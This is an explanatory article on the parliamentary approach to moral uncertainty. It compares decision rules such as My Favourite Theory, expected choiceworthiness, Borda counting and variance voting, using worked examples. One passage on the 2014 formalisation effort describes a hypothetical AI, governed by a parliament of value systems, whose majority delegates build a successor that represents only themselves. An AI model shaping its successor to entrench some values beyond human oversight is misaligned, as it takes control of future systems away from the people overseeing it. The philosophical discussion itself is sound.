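# Moral Parliaments: Giving Rival Ethical Theories Votes or Resources in Proportion to Credence

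## The problem: acting when unsure which moral theory is right

A moral parliament is a method for deciding what to do under moral uncertainty, that is, when one does not know which ethical theory is correct. The person imagines an assembly in which every theory she finds at all plausible has delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks it is, and she does what that assembly would decide. Newberry and Ord (2021) recount in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and then developed it with Toby Ord. Other philosophers have since replaced the voting with bargaining, or have given each theory a share of the person's money to spend.

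Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right, and it can remain even when the relevant facts are known. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do in either case, but she does not know whether she must give it away, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers. Similarly, a government can understand every effect of a carbon tax and still be unsure whether to adopt it if its members do not know how to weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive now.

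MacAskill and colleagues think we are unlikely to avoid this problem by settling on the right theory first, because careful, well-read people still disagree about ethics and people generally trust their own judgement too much. In the psychological studies they cite, subjects who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can test moral beliefs this way directly, but it would be odd if people judged their own reliability well only in ethics.

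### Credence and choiceworthiness

A person's credence in a theory is how probable she thinks it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism (the view that one ought to produce the greatest total welfare) thinks it is 30% likely to be true. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it.

Moral theories differ in how much information they give about choiceworthiness. Some only rank options from best to worst. For such a theory, scoring three options 3, 2 and 1 is equivalent to scoring them 1,000, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. Other theories also fix how large the gap between two options is compared with another gap. Under utilitarianism, the standard example, the step from the worst option to the middle one might matter five times as much as the step from the middle one to the best.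 MacAskill and colleagues call these interval-scale theories. Temperature scales work in a similar way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but they agree on which of two temperature rises is larger and by what ratio.

If the choiceworthiness scores CW represent an interval-scale theory, then so do the scores k × CW + c, for any positive k and any c. The choice of k makes no difference within the theory, but changing k changes how much the theory counts when someone averages its scores with a rival's. Setting k therefore requires an intertheoretic comparison, a judgement about how many units of choiceworthiness on one theory equal one unit on the other, and this judgement can't be derived from either theory alone.

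### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord combine these ideas in a small example. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry for dinner. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views. Human Welfare is a utilitarian view that counts only human beings. Vertebrate Welfare also counts animals such as pigs but treats the welfare of clams as negligible. Animal Welfare counts pigs and clams alike. No Pork forbids eating pork and is deontological, meaning it holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results.

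| View | Kira's credence | Meals it permits | Meals it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | pork pie | linguine, curry |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | linguine | pork pie, curry |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | curry | pork pie, linguine |
| No Pork | 20% | linguine, curry | pork pie |

Each of the three welfare views permits only the option that produces the most welfare, as that view counts it. Human Welfare therefore rules out the curry, because Kira would enjoy it less than the pie and nothing else matters to the choice on that view.

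Under the simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, she follows the theory in which she has most credence. Her favourite is Human Welfare, so she orders the pork pie, a choice she thinks is 60% likely to be wrong. The rule is easy to apply and never requires comparing theories. Gustafsson and Torpman (*In defence of my favourite theory*, 2014) also argue that it yields consistent choices over time. Its main rivals, they argue, either are vulnerable to moral versions of the money pump (a series of trades, each acceptable on its own, that leaves the trader worse off) or need some non-arbitrary way of comparing theories.

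The rule's verdict, however, depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Kira notices that Human Welfare comes in two slightly different versions, which agree about dinner, and gives each of them 20%. Vertebrate Welfare, at 30%, is now her favourite theory, so she must order the linguine, although her opinion of each meal has not changed. In a starker example from Newberry and Ord, someone has 10% credence in egoism, the view that one should serve only one's own interests, and 90% in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten varieties. Each variety gets 9%, so the rule requires this person to act as an egoist despite being 90% sure that egoism is false.

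Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as versions of one theory if the person is certain that she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this makes matters worse, because real people are hardly ever certain of that. They imagine Tracy, who is almost sure of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off, but does not know exactly how much more. Her credence is split among 98 prioritarian theories at 1% each, which differ only in rare cases, and utilitarianism at 2%. Under My Favourite Theory, she must then do what utilitarianism recommends, even when all 98 other theories forbid it. The argument from consistency has also held up poorly. Gustafsson later found, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that the rule can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according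 to every theory the person has any credence in. He found the same fault in other rules that avoid intertheoretic comparisons.

One fix is to add up the support for each option instead of comparing theories. Under My Favourite Option, Kira chooses the option most likely to be permissible. The pie has a 40% chance of being permissible, the curry 30% (10% from Animal Welfare and 20% from No Pork) and the linguine 50% (30% from Vertebrate Welfare and 20% from No Pork), so she orders the linguine. Splitting Human Welfare into two theories doesn't change these totals.

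But the rule ignores how much is at stake. If Human Welfare is true and Kira orders the curry, a little pleasure is lost at one meal, whereas if Animal Welfare is true and she orders the linguine, creatures that matter morally are mistreated and killed. My Favourite Option counts each choice only as "impermissible" under the theory that forbids it.

MacAskill and colleagues describe a medical case in which this blindness does more damage. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte to 100, while splitting it would bring each of them to 49. Susan is certain that she should maximise total welfare, and she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Giving the whole vial to either patient has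 a 50% chance of being right. Splitting it has no chance of being right, because another option is slightly better on each theory. My Favourite Option therefore rules out the split, which is the only choice that avoids any risk of a grave wrong.

### Weighing the stakes

Susan's case suggests a rule that multiplies. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, takes the score that each theory gives an option, weights it by the credence in that theory and adds up the results:

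EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … 

Here C(T₁) is the credence in the first theory, CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness that theory assigns to option A, and the sum runs over all the theories. If Anne's welfare counts equally on both of Susan's theories, giving everything to Anne scores 50 on each. Giving everything to Charlotte scores 0 on one and 100 on the other, so both options average 50. Splitting scores 49 and 98, which averages 73.5, so MEC selects splitting.

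The main argument for MEC is that we already handle other kinds of uncertainty this way. A person offered $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7 should pay up to ten cents for the bet, even though the digit is fixed by mathematical necessity rather than chance. MacAskill and colleagues also describe Sophie, who thinks it wrong to eat any animal that is a person and is unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens can experience or what makes something a person. If moral and factual doubt called for different rules, she might have to put a great deal of effort into finding out which kind she has before she could order lunch, which seems absurd.

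Kira's case as described contains no scores, so MEC gives no strict verdict, but Newberry and Ord judge that it would plausibly favour the lentil curry. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose the curry scores 0 on every view. Compared with the curry, the linguine gives Kira 1 extra unit of enjoyment and the pie gives her 2. On the views that count these harms, harm to pigs subtracts 100 units and harm to clams subtracts 50. The pie scores −200 under No Pork.

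| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 2 | −98 | −98 | −200 | −78.4 |
| Linguine with clams | 1 | 1 | −49 | 0 | −4.2 |
| Lentil curry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The curry wins, although views holding 70% of Kira's credence mildly prefer the linguine. The 10% in Animal Welfare outweighs them because much more is at stake on that view. The result depends on how much harm to clams that view counts. With these credences, the linguine would win if the harm were below 8 units, and a reader who finds 50 too high for a plate of clams has no reason to accept the verdict.

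### Missing comparisons and fanaticism

The first serious difficulty for MEC is also easy to miss in that table. The three welfare views all count Kira's enjoyment, which gives them something like a common unit, but No Pork has no such link with them. The −200 is made up, and nothing in the prohibition on pork or the theory of welfare would correct it. That doesn't matter in this example, because the pie comes last whatever penalty No Pork attaches to it.

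Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, describes a harder case, in which a woman could push one person in front of a train to save five. She has some credence in utilitarianism, which requires the push, and some in Kantianism, which forbids it. To weigh the theories against each other, she needs to know how bad letting five die is on the first compared with killing one on the second. Suppose that she is 80% confident in utilitarianism, on which pushing gains four lives, and that the Kantian wrong of killing is equivalent to the loss of k lives. Pushing has the higher expected choiceworthiness if 0.8 × 4 exceeds 0.2 × k, which means k must be below 16. It is hard to see how she could find out whether k is 5 or 500.

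Philosophers disagree about whether different moral theories' scores can be compared, even in principle. MacAskill and colleagues think they often can. For the remaining cases, they propose rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance across the options, which is one of the voting rules of the 2010s. Theories that only rank options pose a further problem because they provide no scores to average.

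The second difficulty, fanaticism, would remain even if the first were solved. A decision rule is fanatical if it lets a theory with tiny credence control the decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any animal, even the smallest insect and even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. If someone gives this theory a credence of one in ten thousand, a drive that kills a thousand insects carries an expected wrong a tenth as bad as killing a human being, which few errands could justify. This happens because MEC multiplies credence by stakes and sets no limit on the stakes.

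### Whether moral uncertainty matters at all

Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty poses a problem. Harman holds that a person's moral credences are usually irrelevant to what she ought to do, because believing a false moral view is no excuse for acting on it. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, argues that a mere chance that eating meat is wrong should not change what anyone eats. He also argues that wanting to avoid wrongness as such, rather than the things that make acts wrong, is an unattractive motive, which he calls moral fetishism.

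The usual reply is that "do what the true theory requires" gives no guidance to someone who does not know which theory is true. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, argues that rules that take account of moral probabilities specify a person's best attempt at doing what she has reason to do, and that an agent who is unsure has nothing better to go on. MacAskill and colleagues answer the charge of fetishism by noting that a decent person can care both about the suffering of animals and about whether she is acting wrongly. These replies seem sufficient to keep the question open, but they leave Harman's point about blame largely unanswered. Even if Susan made the best attempt available to her, it is still unclear whether a bigot's best attempt excuses him.

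Anyone who does accept the question needs a rule that takes stakes into account without letting them dominate the decision. Under the parliamentary proposal, credence alone determines how much influence a theory has, and the theory, or imagined delegates acting for it, decides where to use that influence. No Pork would have 20% of the seats in Kira's assembly however wrong it held eating pork to be. Its delegates could save their bargaining strength for decisions where pork is an option and give way on the others, but they could not gain seats by raising their estimate of how wrong eating pork is.

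In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe Jane, who plans to give away her fortune but is torn between two moral theories. One favours deworming pills for distant children, and the other favours local soup kitchens. Their intuition, which they think many people share, is that she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. If she is 70% confident in the first theory, the deworming programme gets 70% of the fortune, and it would get no more if that theory rated deworming a thousand times as important.

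## The first moral parliament, 2006 to 2014

Bostrom first described the parliament publicly on 1 January 2009, in a short post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (Bostrom, 2009) starts with a case where averaging seems to go wrong even between two theories that judge acts only by their results. A person divides her credence between total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest happiness per person. She could create a new person who would be happy, but less happy than the people who already exist. This might add 5 units to the total and take 2 from the average. Bostrom could not see how to turn those numbers and her credences into a decision, and theories that don't judge acts by their results at all make the problem harder.

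He wrote that the best he and Ord had managed was a kind of metaphor, an imaginary parliament in which mutually exclusive theories have delegates in proportion to their probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote.

Bostrom added the condition that the delegates believe each vote is a lottery, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of being carried out. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

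The delegates are made to believe in a lottery so that a group with more than 50% of the votes still has a reason to bargain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 delegates for one theory and 40 for another disagree about two issues. Winning the first issue is worth 1 to the larger group and 3 to the smaller. Winning the second is worth 3 to the larger group and 1 to the smaller. If everyone knows that the majority decides, the 60 win both votes and have no reason to talk to the 40. If they believe in the lottery, the 60 expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.4 without a deal, and the 40 expect 1.6. If each group instead gives the other all its votes on the issue it cares less about, each is certain of 3. They therefore make the deal, and the smaller group wins the first issue by 100 votes to none. Because the person never actually draws lots, she never has to do what only a handful of delegates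 wanted. Newberry and Ord built their 2021 formal version around this lottery.

Bostrom wanted delegates who care more about some issues than others because this gives a minority something to trade. His example is a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly serve her own satisfaction but make concessions on the issues that matter most to the utilitarian delegates. She might give part of her income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future) and otherwise live selfishly. Under My Favourite Theory she would give nothing, whereas under MEC she might have to give nearly everything, since total utilitarianism counts every future life.

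Bostrom thought the model avoided the "dangerous and unstable extremism" of obeying one's favourite theory. It would still let a person pursue unusual projects with very large benefits, provided they did not trample on what other major theories regard as central. He also said the model was probably not literally correct and was under-determined, meaning that the description did not settle what the parliament would do.

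### Why not just average?

Hanson objected in the comments that moral uncertainty should be handled like any other kind, by maximising expected utility. Bostrom replied that many ethical systems do not fit into standard decision theory, so it is hard to see how to combine them that way. Wei Dai recounts the exchange in *Value uncertainty and the singleton scenario* (2010).

Another commenter thought this was no obstacle, because one can write any computable morality as a utility function. Bostrom replied that if we represent Kantianism as a theory that gives every lie an infinitely negative score, someone with 0.01% credence in it would have to obey it over every theory with finite scores, even if she were virtually certain that one of those was true. He also doubted that the infinite score would capture the structure of Kantian ethics. A Kantian will refuse to lie even when one lie now would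 save her from having to tell ten later, whereas a theory that merely scored lies as very bad would tell her to lie once.

Hanson's objection also raises the question of what to do if one is unsure about decision theory itself. Bostrom conceded that one can always doubt the framework too. He compared our position to that of the philosopher Otto Neurath's sailors, who must rebuild their ship at sea. He thought it reasonable to start with a limited problem and extend the method later, and he was not sure whether the parliament was itself a sort of moral theory.

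His reply to Hanson works only for theories that can't readily be scored. Dai therefore took a case where scoring is possible, in which a person is certain that only results matter but unsure how much she values them. A commenter on his post simplified the case. Someone thinks action A is 99.9% likely to be worth 0 by her own values and 0.1% likely to be worth 1,000,000, while action B is certainly worth 1. A has an expected value of 1,000, so averaging selects A. In a parliament that meets only once, B wins by 999 delegates to 1.

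Dai's own version had practical consequences, because the long shot was working to bring about a "singleton", a single power controlling the whole future. He could not say which method was right.

Ord replied that he and Bostrom would simply multiply in such a case. They treated moral and factual doubt alike as far as possible and used the parliament for cases where the multiplication seemed undefined, such as how much happiness matters as much to a utilitarian as a broken promise does to a Kantian. He saw bargaining as a way to get the hard cases mostly right instead of remaining silent about them, and did not think it was a plausible candidate for a "unique canonical answer". He added that a delegate who cared intensely about one vote could offer to give way on most future ones. Dai pointed out that this would not help a theory with a credence of one in ten billion, whose delegate has almost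 nothing to offer. Many people would count that as a merit, since it is how the parliament resists fanaticism. But the person in the commenter's case accepts the arithmetic, so it is harder to see why she should ignore it.

Another objection to Dai's post is that the delegates would undervalue moral inquiry. Suppose the person could press a button to get new evidence about ethics, which would raise some theories' shares of the seats and lower others'. A rational person's current credence in a theory equals the average of the credences she expects to have after seeing the evidence. No delegate can therefore expect to gain seats from pressing the button, and none will give up much to have it pressed, although finding out what is right seems very valuable. One suggested repair is for each delegate to make predictions on the assumption that its own theory is true. Each would then expect the evidence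 to win it seats, and all would vote to give something up to get it.

### A parliament of idealised selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson borrowed the parliament for a different purpose in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013). CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", is a proposal that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2004. He suggested that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and act on that instead of on a list of values from its designers. Personal CEV applies the same idea to one individual.

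Personal CEV resembles older theories in moral philosophy, on which something is good for you if a fully informed and rational version of you would advise you to pursue it. David Sobel raised several objections to these theories in 1994, including that a person's outlook changes over a lifetime, so there are many idealised versions of her, and they may give conflicting advice. Muehlhauser and Williamson propose simulating versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development, and seating some of them in a parliament where they vote and trade.

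The parliament also avoids Sobel's objections to another method, in which one idealised self lives through every possible life in turn, with amnesia in between, and then remembers them all at once. Sobel thought this might drive the self mad. The parliament does not resolve his worry that a near-perfect self might judge that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

The delegates here represent versions of one person, and nothing in the proposal plays the role that credence plays in Bostrom's, so it leaves open how many seats each self gets. If most of the lives someone could have led would drive her insane, picking delegates at random might produce what the two called "a vote by the mad". They claimed only that such a parliament could help an AI estimate what a person values, not that its verdict makes something valuable.

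### The attempt to formalise it

In 2014 a group on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, tried to turn the parliament metaphor into a proper model. They copied the Polymath projects, in which mathematicians solve a problem together by posting small steps in blog comments. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* (2014), the post that launched the effort, quoted Bostrom's own list of gaps. He had not specified the voting system or who sets the agenda, and he wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates but had not fully defined it.

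Yudkowsky had already seen that threats were a problem. If the No Pork delegates in Kira's parliament threatened to back something the others find monstrous unless they got their ban, their influence would depend on their ruthlessness as well as on Kira's credence. Yudkowsky wanted delegates who do not "negotiate" quite as real agents do, and he asked whether any form of negotiation matches the right answer or is only an awkward way to approximate it. One participant thought threats were only one example of what goes wrong with clever delegates, especially if a superintelligent AI were running the parliament. This participant proposed replacing the delegates' intelligence with a fixed rule for accepting deals, or replacing the whole parliament with a formula merely inspired by one. The participant admitted, however, that anyone who could write down what the formula should maximise would already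 have solved the problem.

Bostrom's pretence about the lottery also caused difficulty. Harras, a commenter, imagined that most theories agree it is vital to avoid option X, but each has a different favourite among several good options. Suppose ten such theories have 9% credence each, and one theory, with 10%, favours X. Delegates who believe in the lottery see no point in uniting, because X has a 10% chance however they divide their votes. They vote for their favourites, and X wins with the largest single share, although the person is 90% sure that it is terrible. My Favourite Theory has the same problem when someone splits a theory into versions. Participants suggested putting only two options to each vote, or using approval voting, in which delegates can back as many options as they like.

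Two further problems arise when there is nothing to trade. If a person faces one last decision, perhaps on her deathbed, the parliament chooses option A even when A is only mildly better according to a slightly more probable theory and disastrous according to its rival. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was working on moral uncertainty with Ord and MacAskill, added a case with three equally probable theories. One ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A and the last C, A, B. Two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. A person who followed her parliament from one choice to the next could keep cycling through the options, paying a little each time. Both problems suggest that the delegates should bargain before they know which decisions the person will face.

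The organisers had also asked about prisoners' dilemmas, in which each party does better by betraying the other but both would do better if neither did. Participants in two workshops in Boston reported a problem of roughly this kind. If an AI governed by a parliament of value systems is building its successor, a majority can vote for a successor that represents only themselves. All the delegates might be safer if they agreed never to do this, but a delegate who expects to get the chance first may refuse. Nothing the workshops tried reliably prevented such votes.

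Someone then asked whether the parliament was needed, since each theory could score the available actions and the person could put the scores on a common scale and average them, weighted by credence. The suggested scale divided each theory's scores by its largest one. Cotton-Barratt noted that this isn't well defined, because adding 10 to all of a theory's scores leaves its preferences the same but changes the result of the division. He favoured rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, and called this the most natural method of this type.

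Another participant suspected that vote trading amounted to such a rescaling. Cotton-Barratt tested this on a small example in which a person will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, with equal probability.

| Option | Score on Theory I | Score on Theory II |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 |

The theories mirror each other, so any rescaling that treats them equally leaves these scores in proportion. With credence p in Theory I, the average favours C over D if p exceeds 2(1 − p), that is, if p is above two thirds. At exactly two thirds, C and D tie.

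Cotton-Barratt used the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Without a deal, each theory gets its way with a probability equal to its credence. At p = 2/3, this gives Theory I an expected value of 1 and Theory II an expected value of 1/2. Suppose they agree to choose A, and then to choose C with probability y and D otherwise. Theory I gains y/2 and Theory II gains 1/2 − y. The product is largest when y is 1/4, so they would choose D with probability 3/4.

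A tie is compatible with any mixture, so the conflict is clearer at a slightly higher p. At p = 0.7 the average selects C outright, while the same bargaining calculation gives C a probability of only 0.325. Giving Theory I extra bargaining weight to match its extra delegates, a correction Cotton-Barratt accepted, raises that probability to about 0.4.

He concluded that the parliament does not match any single rescaling. An efficient compromise like this one still amounts to a weighted sum of the theories' scores, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, but the weights have to change with the person's credences. In the example, a unit on Theory I is worth one unit on Theory II when p is two thirds, and about 0.86 units when p is 0.7. Oddly, each unit on Theory I counts for less as the person becomes more confident in that theory.

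## Moral theories as voters: Borda counting and variance voting, 2010 to 2020

While the LessWrong group tried to turn Bostrom's delegates into a model, the philosopher William MacAskill worked on a simpler scheme in which theories vote but do not negotiate. He defended a first version in an Oxford thesis in 2010, argued in the journal *Mind* in 2016 for treating theories as voters, and gave the fullest account in his 2020 book with Bykvist and Ord.

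The scheme rests on an analogy with social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one collective ranking. MacAskill and colleagues treat moral theories as the voters and each theory's ranking or scores as its preferences. They weight each theory's vote by its credence, much as each country's votes in the European Council reflect its population. MEC then corresponds to the utilitarian method of adding up everyone's welfare. When voters provide only rankings, or scores that can't be compared between voters, social choice theorists use other rules, and MacAskill planned to borrow one.

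Several philosophers had thought there was no good way to weigh rival moral theories under those conditions. James Hudson wrote in 1989 that hedging between theories would be "quite impossible" if their units were incomparable. Edward Gracely concluded in 1996 that one should simply act on the theory most likely to be right.

### Counting ranks

Kant's ethics plausibly only ranks options. As MacAskill and colleagues read it, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which of these two differences is larger. For theories like this they recommend the Borda rule, a voting method. An option's Borda score on a theory is the number of options that rank below it minus the number that rank above it. The rule multiplies each score by the credence in that theory, adds up the results and selects the option with the highest total.

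Their example is Julia, a judge who is very confident that a man accused of murder is innocent. A crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. If she orders a retrial, he will go free later, with much less risk of a riot.

| Theory | Julia's credence | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| A form of common-sense morality | 34% | −2 | 2 | 0 |
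| A deontological theory | 31% | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Credence-weighted total | | −0.60 | 0.68 | −0.08 |

The retrial wins. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, Julia should convict, because 35% is the largest single share. Neither rule accounts for conviction ranking last on the other two theories, while the retrial ranks first or second on all three.

Many voting theorists prefer methods that compare options two at a time and elect any option that beats each of the others. The retrial passes this test too, but MacAskill and colleagues reject such methods because of how they respond to new evidence. In their example, Jane is a military commander with four ways of taking aid through enemy territory and some credence in each of five theories. One pairwise method, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, chooses arming her soldiers heavily. She then hears new arguments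 for a strict theory that forbids killing civilians or engineers as a means to an end, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now chooses bombing an ammunition factory and killing ten engineers, which the strict theory ranks below arming the soldiers. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that under every method of this pairwise kind, raising credence in a theory can lead to an option that the theory ranks lower.

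Under the Borda rule, the new arguments move Jane from bombing a hospital to arming her soldiers, which is an improvement on the strict theory's own ranking. A theorem by H. P. Young also supports the rule. Among methods that award points by rank, it is the only one that declares a complete tie whenever every pair of options has equal support on both sides. Some people will dislike this result, because someone whose credence is split evenly between the orders A, B, C and C, B, A may want to choose B as a compromise, whereas the Borda rule is indifferent. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this would be a kind of risk aversion, which MEC does not include either.

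Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda rule turns rankings into scores. Each step down Julia's table lowers an option's score by two points, although the size of a step has no meaning in the theories. MacAskill and colleagues deny that Borda scores measure choiceworthiness and present them only as a way of reaching a decision.

Julia's retrial would win under almost any spacing of the points, but the result of Jane's first decision depends on the spacing. If first place earns three points, second place two and third place one, which gives the same order as the official scores when there are no ties, the hospital beats the factory by 27 to 26. If third place earned 1.5 points instead, the factory would win by 28 to 27, and nothing in the five theories favours one spacing over the other.

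Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an option. Suppose a runaway train will kill five people. A bystander can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train towards one person, or push a large man into its path.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40% | switch, push, nothing |
| Simple Kantianism | 30% | nothing first, the others tied |
| Sophisticated Kantianism | 30% | nothing, switch, push |

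Multiplying the Borda scores by the percentages gives the switch 50 points, doing nothing 40 and pushing −90. If the switch can go left or right with the same result, and these count as two options, each still scores 50, but doing nothing rises to 60 and wins. Adding a second direction to the switch therefore changes the Borda rule's verdict to letting five people die. In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, Nehring (2018) makes the same complaint about ordinary elections, where the Borda rule is highly sensitive to near-copies of a candidate and to candidates whom every voter ranks below the same rival.

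MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. An option's Borda score is then the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If the switch has size 1/3, its left and right versions split that third, which restores the original verdict. Tarsney doubts that there is any natural way to assign the sizes without making the verdict depend on irrelevant facts about the situation.

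Tarsney's alternative is a pairwise method called the McKelvey uncovered set. Roughly, it eliminates an option only if some rival beats it and does at least as well against every other option. Tarsney argues that this mostly avoids the problem Jane's case raises for pairwise methods. However, it can leave several options, and the person still has to choose among them.

### Rescaling the scores

The Borda rule discards information when theories include how much better one option is than another. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two equally probable theories, one scoring options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0 and the other at 0, 90 and 100. The Borda rule produces a three-way tie, although B is nearly the best option on both theories.

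One can't simply average the scores either, because the second theory's hundreds may be no larger than the first theory's tens. Variance voting first puts both on a common scale. It subtracts the theory's mean score from each of its scores and divides the result by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), so that every theory ends up with the same variance. It then averages as MEC does:

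V(A) = Σ C(Tᵢ) × (CWᵢ(A) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of theory Tᵢ's scores over the options. Statisticians use the same conversion, called a z-score, to compare quantities measured in different units. In the case above, B scores 0.59 and the other two options score −0.30 each. The division by σᵢ sets the theories' relative weight, since subtracting the mean never changes which option wins.

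An invented example shows how this differs from the obvious alternative. Someone has a free Saturday and can visit a friend as she promised, help at an animal shelter, help at a food bank or stay at home. She has 50% credence in a theory on which only the promise matters and 50% in a theory on which only the good she does matters. On the second theory, helping at the shelter and helping at the food bank are equally good.

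| | Visit friend | Shelter | Food bank | Stay at home | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise theory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 |
| Welfare theory | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average with equal ranges | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | | |
| Variance voting | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.21 | −0.79 | | |

In 2000 Ted Lockhart proposed treating all theories' best options as equally good and all their worst options as equally bad. Each theory's scores here already run from 0 to 1, so his rule yields a three-way tie. Variance voting favours the visit because it divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation. The promise theory's scores are less spread out, so its gap grows to 2.31 units (1/0.433), while the welfare theory's grows to 2.

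MacAskill and colleagues reject equal ranges because the method favours theories that sort options into two classes. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion people in lives of agony up to ten billion lives saved. Her remaining 1% is in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. With equal ranges, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as the whole span of the utilitarian scale, which is about twenty billion lives if a life of agony counts as much as a life saved. Even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million, the expected wrong of lying would equal the loss of 200 lives, so Sophie would have to tell the truth. Equalising the variances would make the lie count for far less, because most of her options are close together on the utilitarian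 scale.

### The case for an equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend variance voting with a principle of "equal say": theories with equal credence should have, in some sense, equal influence over what the person does. They illustrate the need for this principle with average and total utilitarianism, the pair that had puzzled Bostrom. If the two theories' units match in a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines the answer to almost every real question about population, because its stakes are far larger than those of average utilitarianism. If the units match in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism determines almost every answer, so either choice favours one theory over the other.

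Sepielli had objected to Lockhart that people can be treated unfairly but theories cannot, and that if a decision is unimportant according to a theory, the person deciding should represent the theory accordingly. MacAskill and colleagues accept this for theories whose units really are comparable. They argue that where no fact settles the comparison, giving theories equal say cannot misrepresent it. Equal say therefore has a narrower role than Lockhart's talk of fairness suggested, and the three defenders of variance voting disagree about whether it has any bearing on how theories really compare.

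They offer two formal arguments. In one, they measure a theory's influence as a distance. With n options, a theory's scores are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Theories that score every option the same have no influence on any decision, and they all lie on one straight line. The further a theory is from that line, the more it can affect the outcome. The closest point on the line gives every option the theory's mean score, so the distance is the square root of the sum of (score − mean)² over the options. This is the standard deviation multiplied by √n. The article equates the distance with the standard deviation, but this error doesn't affect the argument because √n is the same for every theory that scores the same options. Giving theories equal influence therefore means giving them equal variance.

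The argument for variance voting assumes that there are finitely many options, each with equal weight, and that straight-line distance is the right measure. Adding up the differences along each coordinate instead gives a rule that equalises the average distance from the median score. Taking only the largest difference gives a rule that equalises the range, as Lockhart proposed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they concede that it is not obviously correct.

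The other argument adapts the idea of voting power, the probability that one person's vote will decide an election if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. Suppose nobody knows yet how a person's credence will be divided, and she gains a tiny amount of credence in theory T. This can switch her choice from option B to option A only if B was ahead by less than the extra credence adds to A's score relative to B's. That amount is proportional to the gap between T's scores for A and B, so doubling the gap doubles both the chance of a switch and the gain from one by T's standards. The expected gain is thus proportional to the square of the gap. The squared gaps between all pairs of options, added together, are proportional to the variance, so theories gain equally from extra credence only if their variances are equal.

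The same reasoning equalises the average gap between options if one counts only the chance of changing the decision and ignores the size of the gain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it more natural to count both. The proof also needs assumptions about what a person in complete ignorance would expect, such as that no option is more likely than another to come out on top, and that the chance an option is available does not depend on which others are. Real choices often break the second assumption, since anyone who can tell a lie can usually also keep quiet.

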